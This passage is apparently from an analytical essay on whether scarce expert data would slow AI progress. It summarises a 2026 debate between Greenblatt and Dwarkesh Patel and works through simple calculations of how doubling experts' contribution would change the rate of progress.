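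The second kind of deal would probably persuade more firms, but it would give up most of the 300 years of experience. A bank with 40 analysts produces about 13 years of experience in four months. That should be enough for an AI that learns as efficiently as a person but not for today's models, so exclusive deals solve the problem of access only if AI can already learn from little data.

Forethought guesses that firms facing strong competition could hand most of their work to AI within a year after the intelligence explosion. Once one firm had done so, its competitors would find it hard not to follow. This seems plausible for software or advertising, but a public hospital has less reason to fear a faster rival, and its patients and staff may object to being filmed. Forethought accepts that employees may resist their own replacement, that firms may not trust an AI company to honor their agreement,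 and that legal barriers may delay some uses of customers' data.

### The debate between Greenblatt and Dwarkesh

In August 2026, Ryan Greenblatt and Dwarkesh debated whether a shortage of expert data would prevent AI progress from accelerating rapidly. Greenblatt expects AI to fully automate AI research in about 2030 or 2031. His median date for AI that beats people at every job, including learning on the job, is about 2033. He thinks automated research could produce four or five years of AI progress in one year. Compute would grow little in that year, so he estimates that five years of overall progress would require roughly eight years' worth of progress in algorithms.

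Experts play only a small part in this forecast. Greenblatt thinks AI progress wouldn't have been hugely different if companies had missed the last two doublings of expert data and had only a quarter of what they have now. He also expects a good post-training process built by a current model, with today's methods and very few experts, to do quite well against one that used 2024's methods and a great many experts. Nobody has run that comparison, and he points out that it would be messy because it isn't clear whether a model can train something more capable than itself.

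Dwarkesh answered that AI companies evidently value expert data. Business Insider had just reported that Google was paying close to $2 billion for Mechanize, a start-up that builds AI training environments and in which Dwarkesh has invested. Greenblatt replied that companies spend perhaps 10 or 20 times as much on compute, so by that reasoning compute matters far more. Dwarkesh compared data to oil, which accounts for about 1.5% of GDP even though the economy would stop without it.

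Oil shows that a cheap input can be essential, but Greenblatt was talking about losing three-quarters of the expert data, not all of it. If companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data, the budget-share model gives a slowdown of 6% to 12% for a cut of that size. The slowdown would be much bigger only if expert data were far harder to replace than its price suggests, as Dwarkesh believes.

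He was more worried about what comes later. An AI can practise programming, but he couldn't see how it would learn to run a chip factory or get a bill through Congress without data from those fields. Greenblatt's answer was to train it in a huge number of varied environments where it has to work out what is going on and learn quickly from feedback. It could then learn an engineer's job at TSMC after starting it. Greenblatt sees early signs of this in how models learn large programs. He estimates that in an hour a model can understand one about as well as a person does after a few weeks, though not as well as someone who has worked on it for two years.

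Dwarkesh objected that a brilliant college graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran wouldn't know what to do. Greenblatt thought a quick learner would do a pretty good job after some time to train, practise and talk to people. They agreed that much depends on how well skills transfer from work that a computer can check to work that it can't. Greenblatt added that being very good at designing chips, robots and factories would be enough for AI to transform the world, even without mastering politics.

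In his introduction to the episode, Dwarkesh wrote that he had expected shortages of compute and expert data to prevent such an acceleration, but that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that it was plausible. He didn't say that he now expected the acceleration, or that expert data had contributed little so far.

Dwarkesh Patel's and Greenblatt's dates are closer than their arguments suggest. In December 2025 Patel predicted that AI companies would release an early form of learning on the job in 2026, and that reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. That would be about 2031 to 2036, which includes Greenblatt's 2033. They disagreed more about how suddenly it would happen. Patel expected rivals to copy each advance, and the benefits of experience to shrink as more copies of a model did the same job. For example, the first 1,000 AI consultants would learn more from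 their work than the next 1,000.

### An illustration: twice the contribution from experts

A simple calculation shows how much difference more expert data could make. If experts supply a share s of the present rate of progress, and their contribution doubles while everything else stays the same, progress runs at

(1 − s) + 2s = 1 + s

times its old rate. With s = 0.25 it is 1.25 times as fast, and with s = 0.6 it is 1.6 times as fast. The lower share is close to the top of Greenblatt's estimate for expert spending above $100 million a year per company. The higher one would suit somebody who thinks experts are behind most of the progress. Neither is a measurement.

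Doubling the number of experts is easier than doubling their contribution, because models need compute to practise on the new tasks. If compute is fixed, the company can take it from other research or have the models make fewer attempts at each task.

| What happens when companies buy twice as many tasks | s = 0.25 | s = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| There is enough spare compute, and the experts' contribution doubles | 1.25 | 1.60 |
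| It doubles, but other research loses compute and achieves 10% less | 1.18 | 1.56 |
| The same compute covers all the tasks, and the contribution grows by 41% | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| The extra tasks add nothing without more compute | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The 41% in the third row is based on the assumption that tasks and compute matter equally, so doubling only the tasks multiplies the contribution by the square root of 2. On that assumption, even someone who credits experts with 60% of progress should expect a gain of only about a quarter. Companies are buying more compute every year, but much of that growth may be needed just to keep progress on its trend.

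The experts' share may also fall. If it dropped steadily from 0.25 to 0.05 over five years, doubling their contribution throughout would add nine months of progress, instead of the 15 months it would add if the share stayed constant. If the share dropped from 0.6 to 0.12, the doubling would add 1.8 years instead of three.

The reason the share falls matters too. If it falls because AI is making other research faster, progress is speeding up anyway and experts matter less. But it could also fall because companies have used up the easy tasks, which would slow progress. In an earlier example, a model gained 6 points a year from compute and methods and 4 from experts. If the experts' 4 points fell to 2, progress would slow from 10 points a year to 8, and their share would be 0.25. Doubling their contribution would then make progress 1.25 times as fast, which would only restore the original 10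 points a year.

If a milestone is six years away at the present rate of progress, a 25% faster rate would save about 14 months, and a 10% faster rate would save about seven. These savings are small compared with the uncertainty in Lifland's forecast for automated coding. He put a 10% chance on it arriving by mid-2027 and a 10% chance on it arriving after 2085.
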